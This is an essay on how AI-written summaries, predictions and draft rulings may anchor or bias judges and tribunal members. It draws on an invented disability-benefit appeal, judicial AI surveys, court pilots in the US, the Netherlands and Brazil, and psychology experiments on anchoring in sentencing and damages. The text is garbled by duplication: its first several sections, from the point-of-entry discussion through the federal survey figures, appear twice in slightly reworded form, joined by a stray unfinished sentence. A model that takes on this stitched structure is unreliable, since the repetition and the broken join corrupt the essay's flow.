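# Anchoring effects when human decision-makers read an AI draft decision

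## Where an AI draft enters a legal decision

An anchor is a value or proposed answer that a person sees before forming their own judgment. Anchoring occurs when the person's final judgment shifts towards the anchor by more than the information in it justifies. For example, a house buyer who has seen a high asking price may offer more than they would have offered based on the house alone. Language models, which are programs that write text by predicting likely next words, are a new source of anchors in legal decisions. Judges, tribunal members and benefits officials can now ask a model to summarise a case file, forecast the outcome or write the ruling. A ruling written this way is a draft decision, a proposed outcome with written reasons, prepared for a person who has the authority to change it before signing.

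How much an AI draft can influence a decision-maker depends on when they receive it and how much of the work is already done in it. Both factors are easiest to see in a single case.

### One appeal, three points of entry

Mrs Dekker, the appellant in an invented case, packed orders in a warehouse until she had to stop because of her back. Her benefit depends on her degree of incapacity, which the benefits agency has set at 35 percent. She appeals, saying that she cannot sit for long and that the figure should be far higher. The 310-page file contains the agency's decision, a report by its doctor, years of notes from her own doctor and, on page 212, a letter from a pain clinic stating that she cannot sit for more than half an hour. A tribunal member reads the file, hears both sides, decides on a percentage, writes the reasons and signs the decision.

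An AI output can enter before the member opens the file. She then first learns about Mrs Dekker from a one-page summary or a finished draft. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, already works in a similar way. He usually starts preparing for a hearing by feeding the filings into an AI tool that returns a timeline and a list of the parties' claims, as Wu reported in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. The closest real example to Mrs Dekker's case is an experiment with AI summaries at the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest Dutch court for social-security appeals. De Rechtspraak, the organisation of the Dutch courts, lists it in its yearly overview, *Jaaroverzicht 2024 AI activiteiten Rechtspraak* (2025).

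The output can also come after the member has read the file but before she has decided. She may be torn between 50 and 70 and ask the system for a figure or a full draft. A Dutch judge in Arnhem did something similar on a smaller scale in June 2024, taking a figure from ChatGPT before settling the amount of damages. According to *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* (van Duin and Rietveld, 2025), the judge stated in the ruling that ChatGPT had helped in estimating the damages and had supplied, among other things, the average lifespan of solar panels.

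The member may instead decide first. She writes 65 on her notepad, gives the system that figure, and asks for a text that explains it. This situation overlaps with the previous one, since a member who leaves the hearing with a feeling of "around 60" and then requests a draft has half decided. A provisional decision recorded before she sees the AI output (an independent first judgment) would show which situation she was in, which is one reason to decide first.

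### What each kind of output leaves to the person

With a summary, the member still weighs the evidence, chooses the percentage and finds the reasons, but the AI selects which parts of the file to put in front of her. If the summary omits the letter on page 212, she may still read it, but she will see it as a detail, and if she is short of time she may not read it at all. A summary can also add things that aren't in the file. Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026), two Dutch court lawyers, give the example in *AI en rechtspraak* of a dispute over a faulty car. The papers mention breakdowns and garage visits, and a language model asked to analyse them reports as settled fact that the buyer complained to the seller in time, because buyers in such cases usually do, although neither party had said so. They add that such output can influence how a judge reads the file even when the judge doesn't rely on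 it in the ruling, and that the parties would have no way of knowing.

A prediction is a score, probability or recommended outcome without full written reasons. A member who is given "Incapacity: 45%" must still do all the reading and writing. She can accept the figure, ignore it or drift towards it, but she has almost nothing to check because she can't see the reasoning that produced it.

A draft decision leaves the member with only a review to do, since it already contains a selection of facts, an outcome and an argument connecting them. Her task changes from answering "What is Mrs Dekker's degree of incapacity?" to answering a narrower question, "Is there anything wrong with this?", which she can do without ever considering the first. However, because the draft's reasons are written down, she can check them for errors, such as a misstatement of page 212.

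Checking an AI draft is harder than it sounds. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes a trial he presided over about a Texas election law, with some 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. After his chambers had published their own ruling on one of the claims, he had an AI tool write findings and conclusions on it. Only two or three of the draft's twelve pages were relevant. The draft applied strict scrutiny, a demanding constitutional test that the plaintiffs had argued for and the defendants had opposed. Rodriguez had applied the same test, but he suspected that the software applied it simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A judge who had not already worked through the claim would have seen a correct legal standard and moved on. This is weak evidence about how well current systems draft, since it involves one judge, one case and a model from 2024, but it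 does show that doing the work first can help a reader notice problems in a draft.

### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Suppose the draft in Mrs Dekker's case proposes 45%, partly on the ground that the file contains no specialist evidence on how long she can sit. Page 212 contains such evidence, so this is a wrong-draft case, meaning one in which the proposed outcome or a material part of its reasoning is wrong.

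She would have arrived at 65 from the file alone, but having seen 45 first, she arrives at 55. If the draft cites comparable rulings that she didn't know, they might justify moving down to, say, 62. The other seven points would be anchoring, which could occur even if every sentence in the draft was true and she read all 310 pages with care.

*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, so that its errors or omissions go unnoticed. Here the member reads that there is no specialist evidence, finds this plausible, and doesn't check. The false sentence goes into the signed decision. This can happen even if the draft's number doesn't influence her. She could reject the 45 and write 65, and the false sentence would still be in the decision.

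Rodriguez describes *confirmation bias* in this setting as accepting an AI result because it fits beliefs already held. Suppose the member has heard a dozen weak back-pain claims that month and thinks Mrs Dekker is exaggerating before reading the draft. The draft's figure of 45 fits that belief, so the member accepts it without scrutiny. When she later reads the pain clinic's letter, she assumes the doctor was being kind to a patient.

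The three biases would have different effects if the same member read the opposite draft, one proposing 80%. Anchoring would pull her above 65%, toward the draft's figure. Automation bias would lead her to miss the draft's errors, whichever direction they pointed. Confirmation bias would lead her to read the draft closely and find its weak spots, because this time she disagrees with it.

Anchoring and automation bias occur together in practice. Reading the draft before the file can give a decision-maker a belief that they then try to confirm, and if they don't open a cited page, they may miss evidence that would have weakened the anchor. So it isn't surprising that people use the terms loosely. Rodriguez, for example, writes that a judge may become "anchored" to an AI response and calls this automation bias. The distinction matters because requiring decision-makers to open every cited page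 would address much of the automation bias but might barely reduce anchoring.

A draft's effect depends on when the member reads it. If she reads it before the file, she has no view of the case to weigh against it. If she reads it after deciding, its 45 can no longer influence the outcome unless she reopens the decision, but she can still sign false reasons. Confirmation bias can affect the draft before she reads it, through the instruction she types. When Rodriguez tried a second time with his election case, he asked the tool for conclusions "showing how" the challenged provision had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and he got ten pages that impressed him. He acknowledges that he had to build some judgments and assumptions into the request. That is harmless for a judge who has already ruled. But a member who only leans towards 45 and asks for a text showing why Mrs Dekker can do desk work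 will get one, and she may mistake it for a second opinion.

### How common drafting is

US federal judges still rarely had AI write rulings at the end of 2025. The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which reports an email survey that December of 502 judges, randomly sampled from the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of these, 112 (22.3%) replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%). Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions.

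That 1.8% is two of the 110 judges who answered the question, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 0.2% to 6.4%. Another 4.5%, five judges, said they used AI to "inform decisions", and two ticked "make decisions", though it is unclear what they understood by it. Some answers were also inconsistent. Of the judges who said they did not use AI in their work (51%), fifteen had reported a few questions earlier that they used one of the listed tools. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports a margin of error of about nine percentage points for the survey's overall findings. It also reports the researchers' warning that judges with strong opinions on AI may have been more likely to respond, and that some may have shaded their answers to look good, as a judge who lets a chatbot write opinions has an obvious reason to do.

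I would guess the larger gap is elsewhere.

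## Where an AI draft enters a legal decision

An anchor is a value or proposed answer that a person sees before forming a judgment. Anchoring is a shift of the final judgment towards that anchor beyond what the information in it justifies. For example, a house buyer who has seen a high asking price may offer more than they would have based on the house alone. Language models, programs that write text by predicting likely next words, are a new source of anchors in law. Judges, tribunal members and benefits officials can now ask such a program to summarize a case file, forecast the outcome or write the ruling. A ruling written this way is a draft decision, a proposed outcome with written reasons for a person who has the authority to change it before signing.

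How much an AI draft can influence the decision-maker depends on when they receive it and how much of the work the AI has already done.

### One appeal, three points of entry

Mrs Dekker, an invented appellant, packed orders in a warehouse until back trouble forced her to stop. Her benefit depends on her degree of incapacity, which the benefits agency has set at 35 percent. She says she cannot sit for long and that the figure should be far higher. The 310-page file contains the agency's decision, its doctor's report, years of notes from her own doctor and, on page 212, a letter from a pain clinic stating that she cannot sit for more than half an hour. A tribunal member reads the file, hears both sides, decides on a percentage, writes the reasons and signs the decision.

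An AI output can reach the member before she opens the file, so that she first learns about Mrs Dekker's case from a one-page summary or a finished draft. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, already works in a similar way. He usually starts preparing for a hearing by feeding the filings into an AI tool that returns a timeline and the parties' claims, as Wu reported in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. The closest real example to Mrs Dekker's case is Dutch. The *Jaaroverzicht 2024 AI activiteiten Rechtspraak* (2025), a yearly overview from de Rechtspraak, the organisation of the Dutch courts, lists an experiment with AI summaries at the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the country's highest court for social-security appeals.

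The member may also consult the system after reading the file but before deciding. She might be torn between 50 and 70, for example, and ask for a figure or a full draft. A Dutch judge in Arnhem did something similar on a smaller scale in June 2024. Van Duin and Rietveld (2025) report in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* that the judge acknowledged estimating damages partly with the help of ChatGPT, which supplied information including the average lifespan of solar panels.

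The member may also decide before asking for a draft. She writes 65 on her notepad, gives the system that figure, and asks for a text that explains it. This case isn't always distinct, since a member who leaves the hearing with a feeling of "around 60" and then requests a draft has only half decided. An independent first judgment, a provisional decision that she records before seeing the AI output, would show whether she had already decided, which is part of the case for deciding first.

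### What each kind of output leaves to the person

When a member works from an AI summary, she still has to weigh the evidence, choose the percentage and find the reasons, but the AI has selected which material to put in front of her. If the summary omits page 212, she may still read the letter, but she will treat it as a detail, and if she is short of time she may not read it at all. A summary can also add facts that are not in the file. Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026), in *AI en rechtspraak*, give the example of a dispute over a faulty car in which the papers mention defects and garage visits. A language model asked to analyse them may present it as settled that the buyer complained in time, because that is often part of the story in such cases, even though neither party said so. The two Dutch court lawyers also point out that AI output can influence how a judge reads the file without the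 parties knowing, even when the ruling does not expressly rely on it.

A prediction is a score, probability or recommended outcome without full written reasons. A member given the prediction "Incapacity: 45%" still has to do all the reading and writing herself. She can accept the figure, ignore it or let her own estimate drift towards it, but without full reasons she has almost nothing to check for errors.

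A draft decision comes with the facts already selected, the outcome chosen and an argument connecting them. The member's task changes from assessing Mrs Dekker's degree of incapacity to checking whether anything is wrong with the draft, and she can do that without ever settling on a percentage of her own. However, a reader can check the draft's reasons, and any misstatement of the medical evidence is at least in writing.

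Checking an AI draft is harder than it sounds. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes a trial he presided over about a Texas election law, with some 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. After his chambers had published their own findings, he had an AI tool write findings and conclusions on one of the claims. Only two or three of its twelve pages were relevant. The draft applied strict scrutiny, a demanding constitutional test that the plaintiffs had argued for and the defendants had opposed. Rodriguez had applied the same test, but he suspected that the tool had used it simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A judge who read the draft before analyzing the case could have seen a correct legal standard and moved on. The example shows what a reader can notice after doing the work first, but one judge's experience with one case and a 2024 model is weak evidence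 about how well current systems draft.

### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Suppose the draft in Mrs Dekker's case proposes 45%, partly because the file supposedly contains no specialist evidence on how long she can sit. Page 212 contains such evidence, so this is a wrong-draft case, meaning that the proposed outcome or a material part of the reasoning is wrong. The member can make several kinds of mistake with such a draft.

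She may anchor on the draft's figure. She would have arrived at 65 from the file alone, but after seeing 45 first, she arrives at 55. Some of that movement may be sensible, since comparable rulings cited in the draft that she didn't know about might justify a step down to, say, 62. The other seven points are anchoring, which could occur even if every sentence in the draft were true and she had read all 310 pages carefully.

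Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, and so missing its errors or omissions. Here the member reads in the draft that there is no specialist evidence, finds this plausible, and signs the decision without checking, so the false statement stays in. This can happen without anchoring, since she could reject the draft's 45, write 65, and still miss the error.

Rodriguez describes confirmation bias in this setting as accepting an AI result because it fits what one already believes. Suppose the member has heard a dozen weak back-pain claims that month and, before reading the draft, thinks Mrs Dekker is exaggerating. She accepts the draft's figure of 45 because it fits that belief. When she later reads the pain clinic's letter, she assumes the doctor was being kind to a patient.

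One way to distinguish these biases is to imagine the same member reading the opposite draft, one that proposes 80%. Anchoring would leave her above 65, because it pulls her toward the draft's figure. Automation bias would make her miss the new draft's errors, whichever direction they point. Confirmation bias would make her check the text line by line and find its weak spots, because this time she disagrees with it.

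In practice, anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias overlap. Reading a draft before the file can give a decision-maker the belief they then try to confirm. If they don't open a page the draft cites, they may miss evidence that would have moved them away from its conclusion. Understandably, people use the terms loosely. Rodriguez writes that a judge may become "anchored" to an AI response and gives automation bias as another name for this. The distinction matters because a rule requiring decision-makers to open every cited page would catch many errors missed through automation bias, but might barely reduce anchoring.

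The draft's effect depends on when the member reads it. If she reads it before the file, she has no view of her own to compare it with. If she reads it after deciding, the 45 can no longer change the outcome unless she reopens it, but she can still sign false reasons. Confirmation bias can enter before the draft is written, through the instruction she types. On his second attempt with his election case, Rodriguez asked the tool for conclusions "showing how" the challenged provision had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and he got ten pages that impressed him. He acknowledges that he had to build some judgments and assumptions into the request. That is harmless for a judge who has already ruled. But a member who only leans towards 45 and asks for a text showing why Mrs Dekker can do desk work will probably get one, and she may see it as a second opinion.

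### How common drafting is

Few US federal judges were using AI to write rulings at the end of 2025. The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which reports a short email survey sent that December to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of those sampled, 112 (22.3%) replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the main use, at 30.0%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions.

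That 1.8% is two of the 110 judges who answered the question. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6.4%. Another five judges (4.5%) said they used AI to "inform decisions", and two ticked "make decisions", though it is unclear how they understood that option. Some answers were also inconsistent. Of the 51% who said they did not use AI in their work, fifteen judges had reported using one of the listed tools in an earlier question. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports a margin of error of about nine percentage points for the overall findings. It also reports the researchers' warning that judges with strong opinions on AI may have been more likely to respond and that some may have shaded their answers. Judges who let a chatbot write opinions have an obvious reason not to report it.

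The larger gap is probably in what judges know about their own staff's use of AI. In most chambers a law clerk or an intern writes a good deal of the text, and for nearly every task the judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves. Several didn't know whether their staff used it, and Jaitley and colleagues think the judges more likely under-reported staff use than over-reported it. In 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued court documents containing invented cases and false quotations. Wu reports that they attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern using AI. The member deciding Mrs Dekker's appeal may therefore read an AI draft and think a colleague wrote it.

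The survey does not cover state courts, some of which are moving faster. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began a year-long pilot in March 2026 with Learned Hand, a start-up that builds an AI tool for judges. The pilot covers only certain civil motions for now. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its product. Federal judges are also trying out AI for parts of their work, including jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings (Bloomberg Law, *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say*, 2026).

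### Drafting after the decision

The judges who talk openly about drafting mostly say that they decide first. In his 2025 article, Rodriguez said that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he would file, and would not for the time being. By the following spring, he told Wu that he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has settled on his judgment, in areas of law he knows well. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, also described deciding before having AI draft. Patterson said that he can then add relevant facts, further case law and findings to the draft.

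Judges gave these accounts to a newspaper, and nobody checked them against a dated note of the decision. Patterson's remark also shows that although the outcome is fixed at this stage, part of the support for it comes later, and the draft influences that support.

The Rotterdam district court in the Netherlands tried the same sequence in a criminal case. AI helped to structure and word the sentencing reasons, the part of the judgment that explains how the judges arrived at the sentence. The judges and a court lawyer then reviewed its suggestions and changed them where needed, according to Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site. They put no privacy-sensitive information into the system, and they stress that AI neither took nor prepared any decision. They liked the speed and the clear structure but thought public AI tools were of limited use, partly because of data protection. Advocatie reports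 no comparison with reasons written the usual way, so it is unclear whether the AI's wording changed anything. It could have, because sentencing reasons state how heavily factors such as a criminal record or an expression of remorse counted, and a fluent paragraph may give a factor more weight than the judges gave it when they deliberated.

Rotterdam's trial seems inconsistent with the general Dutch position. In December 2025, de Rechtspraak (2025) stated that judges assess cases without AI and that it was testing AI only in supporting processes. That same month it introduced RechtspraakGPT, a language model for court staff. Beekhof and de Kluiver report that judges and court lawyers may not use it to analyse case documents, weigh evidence or write draft rulings, because it does not meet EU requirements for high-risk AI systems. They report that meeting those requirements will probably take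 at least five more years.

### Courts that build drafting into the system

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which is unrelated to the tool of that name tested in Pakistan, describes several systems that Brazilian courts run themselves. At the Rio de Janeiro State Court, ASSIS connects to the case management software, and a judge can ask it for a draft decision based on the case file and earlier rulings. At the Superior Court of Justice, Logos helps prepare draft rulings, especially for repetitive and high-volume cases. The article also reports that Chinese courts use software that finds similar cases and generates draft judgments.

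Resolution 615/2025 of Brazil's National Council of Justice requires a human to review AI-generated content before it goes into a decision or a draft opinion, and forbids judges to base a ruling on AI output alone. Ferrari and colleagues read it as also barring judges from asking a generative system what they should decide. Ferrari is a federal judge who sat on the working group behind the resolution, so she knows its intent but is not an outside commentator.

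The effect of that last prohibition depends on when the judge requests the draft. If the judge has already decided and tells the system the result, the request is only for wording. But a judge who requests a draft straight from the file gets an outcome without asking the system how to rule, because a draft ruling contains one.

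## How a starting number shifts a judge's decision

A draft decision on damages, a prison term or a degree of incapacity contains a number, and psychologists have studied for half a century how seeing a number affects people's later estimates. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in a 1974 article, students spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who had seen 65 gave much higher estimates than those who had seen 10. In another study, students' guesses at the year of Attila the Hun's defeat rose with the last digits of their own phone numbers.

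*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes a long series of experiments on whether judges' legal knowledge, experience with comparable cases and concern for the outcome make them less susceptible to a stray number. The researchers, one of whom is a federal magistrate judge, hand out a hypothetical case at judicial education conferences. Every judge reads the same facts, but some copies also contain a number that should make little or no difference.

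### A motion that mentioned $75,000

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including anchoring. In the anchoring case, a delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff. The company that owned the truck admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half did so straight away. The other half first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for this kind of claim in federal court. Given the injuries, the motion was frivolous, and almost every judge denied it.

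The judges who never saw the motion awarded $1,249,000 on average. Those who had just rejected it awarded $882,000, or 29% less.

That gap probably overstates the motion's effect on a typical judge. A blog post by Buck (2008) quotes the paper's medians, which were $1 million without the motion and $882,000 with it, only 12% lower. A few very large awards in the group without the motion could account for much of the rest of the gap. The sample was also fairly small. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, includes 116 judges in this comparison and puts the effect at d = 0.42. Here d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individual answers typically lie from the average. Converted to d, the meta-analysis's margin of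 error runs from almost zero to about 0.8. On its own, the experiment is decent evidence that the motion lowered awards, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

Guthrie and colleagues also compared the judges with laypeople. The judges did somewhat better on framing, where a choice changes with the wording of the options, and on the inverse fallacy, which is confusing the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence. They did not do better on the other three errors, which included anchoring.

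### Numbers that judges are supposed to ignore

The same researchers also tested numbers that the law expressly tells judges to disregard, because a magistrate judge may not have thought of $75,000 as something to guard against. They asked judges to imagine having presided over settlement talks in the same injured plaintiff's case, and reminded all of them that they could not use anything the parties had disclosed in those talks. Judges told that the plaintiff would have settled for $175,000 awarded less than judges who saw no figure. In another version, judges told that she would not take less than $10 million awarded more.

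A similar effect appeared when bankruptcy judges reset the interest rate on a trucker's loan. They had to start from the prevailing prime rate and add something for the risk of non-payment. They read that the Supreme Court had recently called the loan's original rate irrelevant, but judges who saw that this rate was 21% still set a higher one than judges who did not see it. This result is less certain, because the margin of error that Bystranowski and colleagues calculate for it just includes zero.

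The largest shift came from a damages figure on a television show. Administrative law judges, who decide cases inside government agencies, assessed damages for an employee whose supervisor had used racial slurs against her and then fired her for complaining. She testified that she had recently seen a "court TV show" in which a similar plaintiff won damages for mental anguish. Half the judges were told that the award on the show was $415,300. Their median award was $50,000, compared with $6,250 among the judges who were not given the figure. Rachlinski and colleagues add that asking judges to explain their decisions did not reduce the effect. That is discouraging for tribunals, where the duty to give reasons is one of the main safeguards against arbitrary figures.

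The researchers do not call all of these shifts irrational. In each experiment, a judge could have moved towards the number because she learned something from it. A defendant who files a motion about $75,000 may be signalling that it thinks the claim is small. A plaintiff's settlement offer is information about what the case is worth. A lender who charged 21% may have known something about the trucker. Using such information would break the rules in the settlement and bankruptcy cases, but it would not be anchoring in the strict sense.

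### Dice

To rule out the possibility that judges follow a starting number because it is informative, an experiment needs a number that carries no information. *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, used the total of two dice. As Rachlinski and colleagues describe it, German judges read about an invented defendant, rolled the dice, and answered whether the sentence should be higher or lower than the total. They then chose a sentence, and those with a high total chose longer sentences than those with a low one.

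The effect was large (d = 0.80 among 52 participants, as calculated by Bystranowski and colleagues), though with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4. Two further experiments in the same article, with 42 and 39 participants, gave similar effects of 0.83 and 0.71. In their wider research on sentencing, Englich and her co-workers found that sentences moved towards the number even when it came from a journalist or a computer science student, or when participants were told that a prosecutor's demand was random.

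Rachlinski and colleagues consider the dice experiment the only direct evidence, among the earlier studies of judges they review, that a transparently irrelevant number affects a sentence. But they caution that rolling dice before sentencing someone is so odd that the judges may not have taken the exercise seriously, and that it is hard to know what the judges thought the dice were for. A judge who thinks she is playing a game may let the dice influence her in a way she would not in court.

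### Miscalculated guidelines in Maryland

Studying sentences from real cases avoids this problem, but prosecutors ask for longer sentences when the crime is worse. A judge who gives longer sentences after higher demands may therefore only be responding to the crime. To rule this out, researchers need cases in which the starting number is wrong for reasons unrelated to the defendant.

Officials in Maryland fill in a form to work out the sentence that the state's guidelines recommend, and Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) found cases where they got it wrong. Because of such a mistake, two defendants with the same record and the same offence can come before a judge with different recommendations. According to Rachlinski and colleagues, the erroneous recommendations influenced the sentences that trial judges imposed, which should not have happened if the judges had relied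 only on the facts.

Of the research that doesn't involve AI, this study comes closest to the case of a judge reading a wrong AI draft. The judges were real, the defendants served the sentences, and the wrong figure looked official. However, the study cannot show how the judges reasoned. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI, describe the result as consistent with anchoring. A judge might have drifted towards the wrong range while weighing the case for herself. Or she might have followed it deliberately because guidelines deserve weight, and not rechecked the sums, which is closer to automation bias. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that raising the federal guideline range creates a significant risk of a higher sentence, even though federal judges do not have to follow it.

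Other court records fit the same pattern but are harder to interpret. In one older American study, judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence in more than 80% of cases. The officers' recommendations may have anchored the judges, or the two may have agreed only because they had read the same file. Judges in Taiwan who set compensation for the unlawful use of land relied heavily on the amounts the parties proposed.

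### What the studies add up to

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies from 1989 to 2018, with 8,549 participants in total. Most were laypeople, such as students and potential jurors. The researchers counted about a quarter (2,177) as legal professionals, including 244 law students.

The researchers had to split the studies by design. Some compared people who saw an anchor with a control group who saw none, and their pooled effect was d = 0.58, with a margin of error from 0.44 to 0.73. Others compared people who saw a low anchor with people who saw a high one, and their pooled effect was d = 0.91, from 0.69 to 1.12. One would expect a larger effect in the second design because the low anchor pulls one group down while the high anchor pulls the other up. They add that people in a control group may think of their own numbers, which spreads out their answers and makes the effect look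 smaller.

If judges sentencing the same defendant typically differ from their average by five months, an effect of 0.58 would move the average sentence by about three months. An effect of 0.91 would mean that judges who saw a high figure gave sentences about four and a half months longer, on average, than judges who saw a low one. This measure does not show how far people moved relative to the anchor, which researchers calculate separately using the anchoring index.

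These figures are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so the ones that found nothing tend to be missing. Bystranowski and colleagues used a standard method that estimates the missing results from the asymmetry in the available ones. This reduced the effects to 0.40 and 0.62, still clearly above zero. In the sentencing example, that would be two and three months. They do not trust the correction completely, since such methods perform poorly when studies differ as much as these did. Among their comparisons with a control group, the unpublished results were also larger on average than the published ones, but this is only weak evidence against the correction because there were just ten of them.

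Anchors affected legal professionals slightly less than laypeople, but chance could easily explain the differences. In studies with a control group, the effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople. In studies comparing a high and a low anchor, it was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople. Few of the studies tested both groups on the same case, so the comparison also mixes different cases and anchors. The results for professionals alone vary far more than the results between the two groups. In three comparisons of a high and a low anchor among experienced international arbitrators, the effects were 1.75, 0.36 and 0.03. Since all three groups were arbitrators, the case and the kind of number seem to matter at least as much as the reader's training.

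The anchor's relevance also made surprisingly little difference. The researchers called an anchor relevant if it was informative or the law required judges to consider it, such as awards in similar cases, and potentially relevant if it came from one of the parties. Irrelevant anchors included awards in unrelated cases and figures that the law excludes. Compared with a control group, the effects were 0.59 for relevant anchors, 0.57 for potentially relevant ones and 0.52 for irrelevant ones, which is a sensible order. The type of number made a larger difference. A plaintiff's demand had an effect of 0.82, while a defendant's counteroffer had an effect of only 0.24, though that figure is based on four results.

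### Four explanations, one burglary

Psychologists disagree about why a starting number shifts a judge's decision. This matters in practice because a remedy that works under one explanation may be useless under another.

In an invented example, a judge has to sentence Mr Visser for burglary. He broke in at night while the family was asleep, and he has an earlier conviction for theft. In his favour, he pleaded guilty, paid for the broken door and has since found a steady job. Based on the file alone, the judge would give him 20 months and would consider anything between 16 and 25 defensible. But before she starts, she sees a note that reads "36 months".

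The oldest explanation is *insufficient adjustment*, in which the judge knows the number on the note is wrong but starts from it and adjusts too little. She starts at 36 months, finds it too high, and tries 32 and then 28, which are also too high. At 25 she reaches a figure she could defend, and she stops there because further thought takes effort. If the number had been 8, she would have adjusted upward and stopped at 16.

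In *selective recall*, which psychologists call selective accessibility, the judge considers whether 36 months could be right by looking for facts that would support it. She thinks of the sleeping family and the earlier theft. She rejects 36, but those facts now come to mind more easily than the job and the guilty plea, so when she weighs the case she sincerely concludes that 25 is right. The consider-the-opposite technique, in which people list reasons why the anchor might be wrong, is based on this explanation.

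The judge may also treat the number as a *hint*. She thinks that whoever wrote down 36 months may know something about Mr Visser that she has overlooked, so she moves up to 25. If an experienced colleague wrote the note after reading the file, this could be justified reliance, which means moving towards advice by as much as its accuracy and independence warrant. If the note belongs to another case, she has been misled, but her reasoning was sound given what she believed.

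Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon (2012) proposed a fourth explanation, *scale distortion*. On this account, the judge still thinks Mr Visser's burglary was fairly serious, but 20 months looks light next to 36, so she needs a bigger number to express the same opinion. Frederick and Mochon tested the idea by asking people to estimate the weights of animals. People who estimated a raccoon's weight first gave lower estimates for a giraffe's weight than people who started with the giraffe. The order did not change their estimates of the giraffe's height or of how many grand pianos would balance it. Estimating the raccoon's weight first had changed what a pound seemed to mean, but not how big people thought the giraffe was. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the researchers who ran the $75,000 experiment compare this to an adult who looks small next to an elephant and large next to a cat.

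### Time, irrelevant numbers and expertise

These explanations differ on how time should affect the judge's decision. If she adjusts step by step, hurrying her should leave her closer to 36, and giving her more time should bring her nearer to 20. Under selective recall, extra time helps only if she uses it to think of different facts. If she takes the number as a hint, extra time should make little difference unless she uses it to find out who wrote the note. It should also make little difference if the number has distorted her sense of the scale.

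*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, December 2025) tested the model's prediction that people with less time stay closer to the anchor. Four studies with 898 participants could not confirm it. Röseler and colleagues concluded that researchers should discard the current version of the model, although they still think some other form of adjustment is the most promising direction for future work.

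Their result is weaker than four failures might suggest. Two of the studies used a visual scale or a choice between two options so that people could answer quickly, and in both the anchoring effect disappeared. Those two studies could therefore hardly show whether time changes the effect, so the case against the model rests mainly on the other two. Participants also made general estimates rather than deciding sentences or damages. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that an extra hour alone will free a judge from the influence of the number in a draft. The hour may well help in a different way, by giving her time to find page 212 of Mrs Dekker's file.

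The idea that people treat numbers as hints is hardest to reconcile with the effect of irrelevant numbers. A judge who has just rolled the dice herself knows that they contain no information about the defendant, yet the roll still influenced the German judges' decisions. The small gap between relevant and irrelevant anchors in the meta-analysis is also difficult to explain if people mainly treat numbers as advice. In a 1996 study of laypeople, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein varied a plaintiff's demand from $20,000 to $1 billion. Awards rose with the demand, but according to Bystranowski and colleagues, the participants did not think the plaintiff's harm was any worse. If they had taken the demand as a clue to the injuries, they should have. The finding fits scale distortion better, since under that explanation only the amount changes.

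If selective recall explains anchoring, the effect should be stronger in studies where people consider the number as a possible answer than in studies that only display it. The German judges considered it when they said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than the number on the dice. Bystranowski and colleagues found that including such a question made no difference among studies with a control group (0.59 and 0.58). Among studies with a high and a low anchor, the effect was larger with the question (1.06) than without it (0.78), but the difference could be due to chance. Other psychologists have reported failures to replicate one of the key experiments behind the theory.

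The evidence for scale distortion is mixed. Sentences often have a legal minimum and maximum. If anchors work by distorting the scale, these limits should weaken them by giving the judge a firmer sense of what a month means. In the meta-analysis, a fixed range was associated with smaller anchoring effects in one type of study and larger effects in the other. Mrs Dekker's degree of incapacity must be between 0 and 100, but there is little reason to think that this protects the member from a draft that proposes 45. However, Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to express them in months rather than years, which is hard to explain unless the scale itself affects the judgment.

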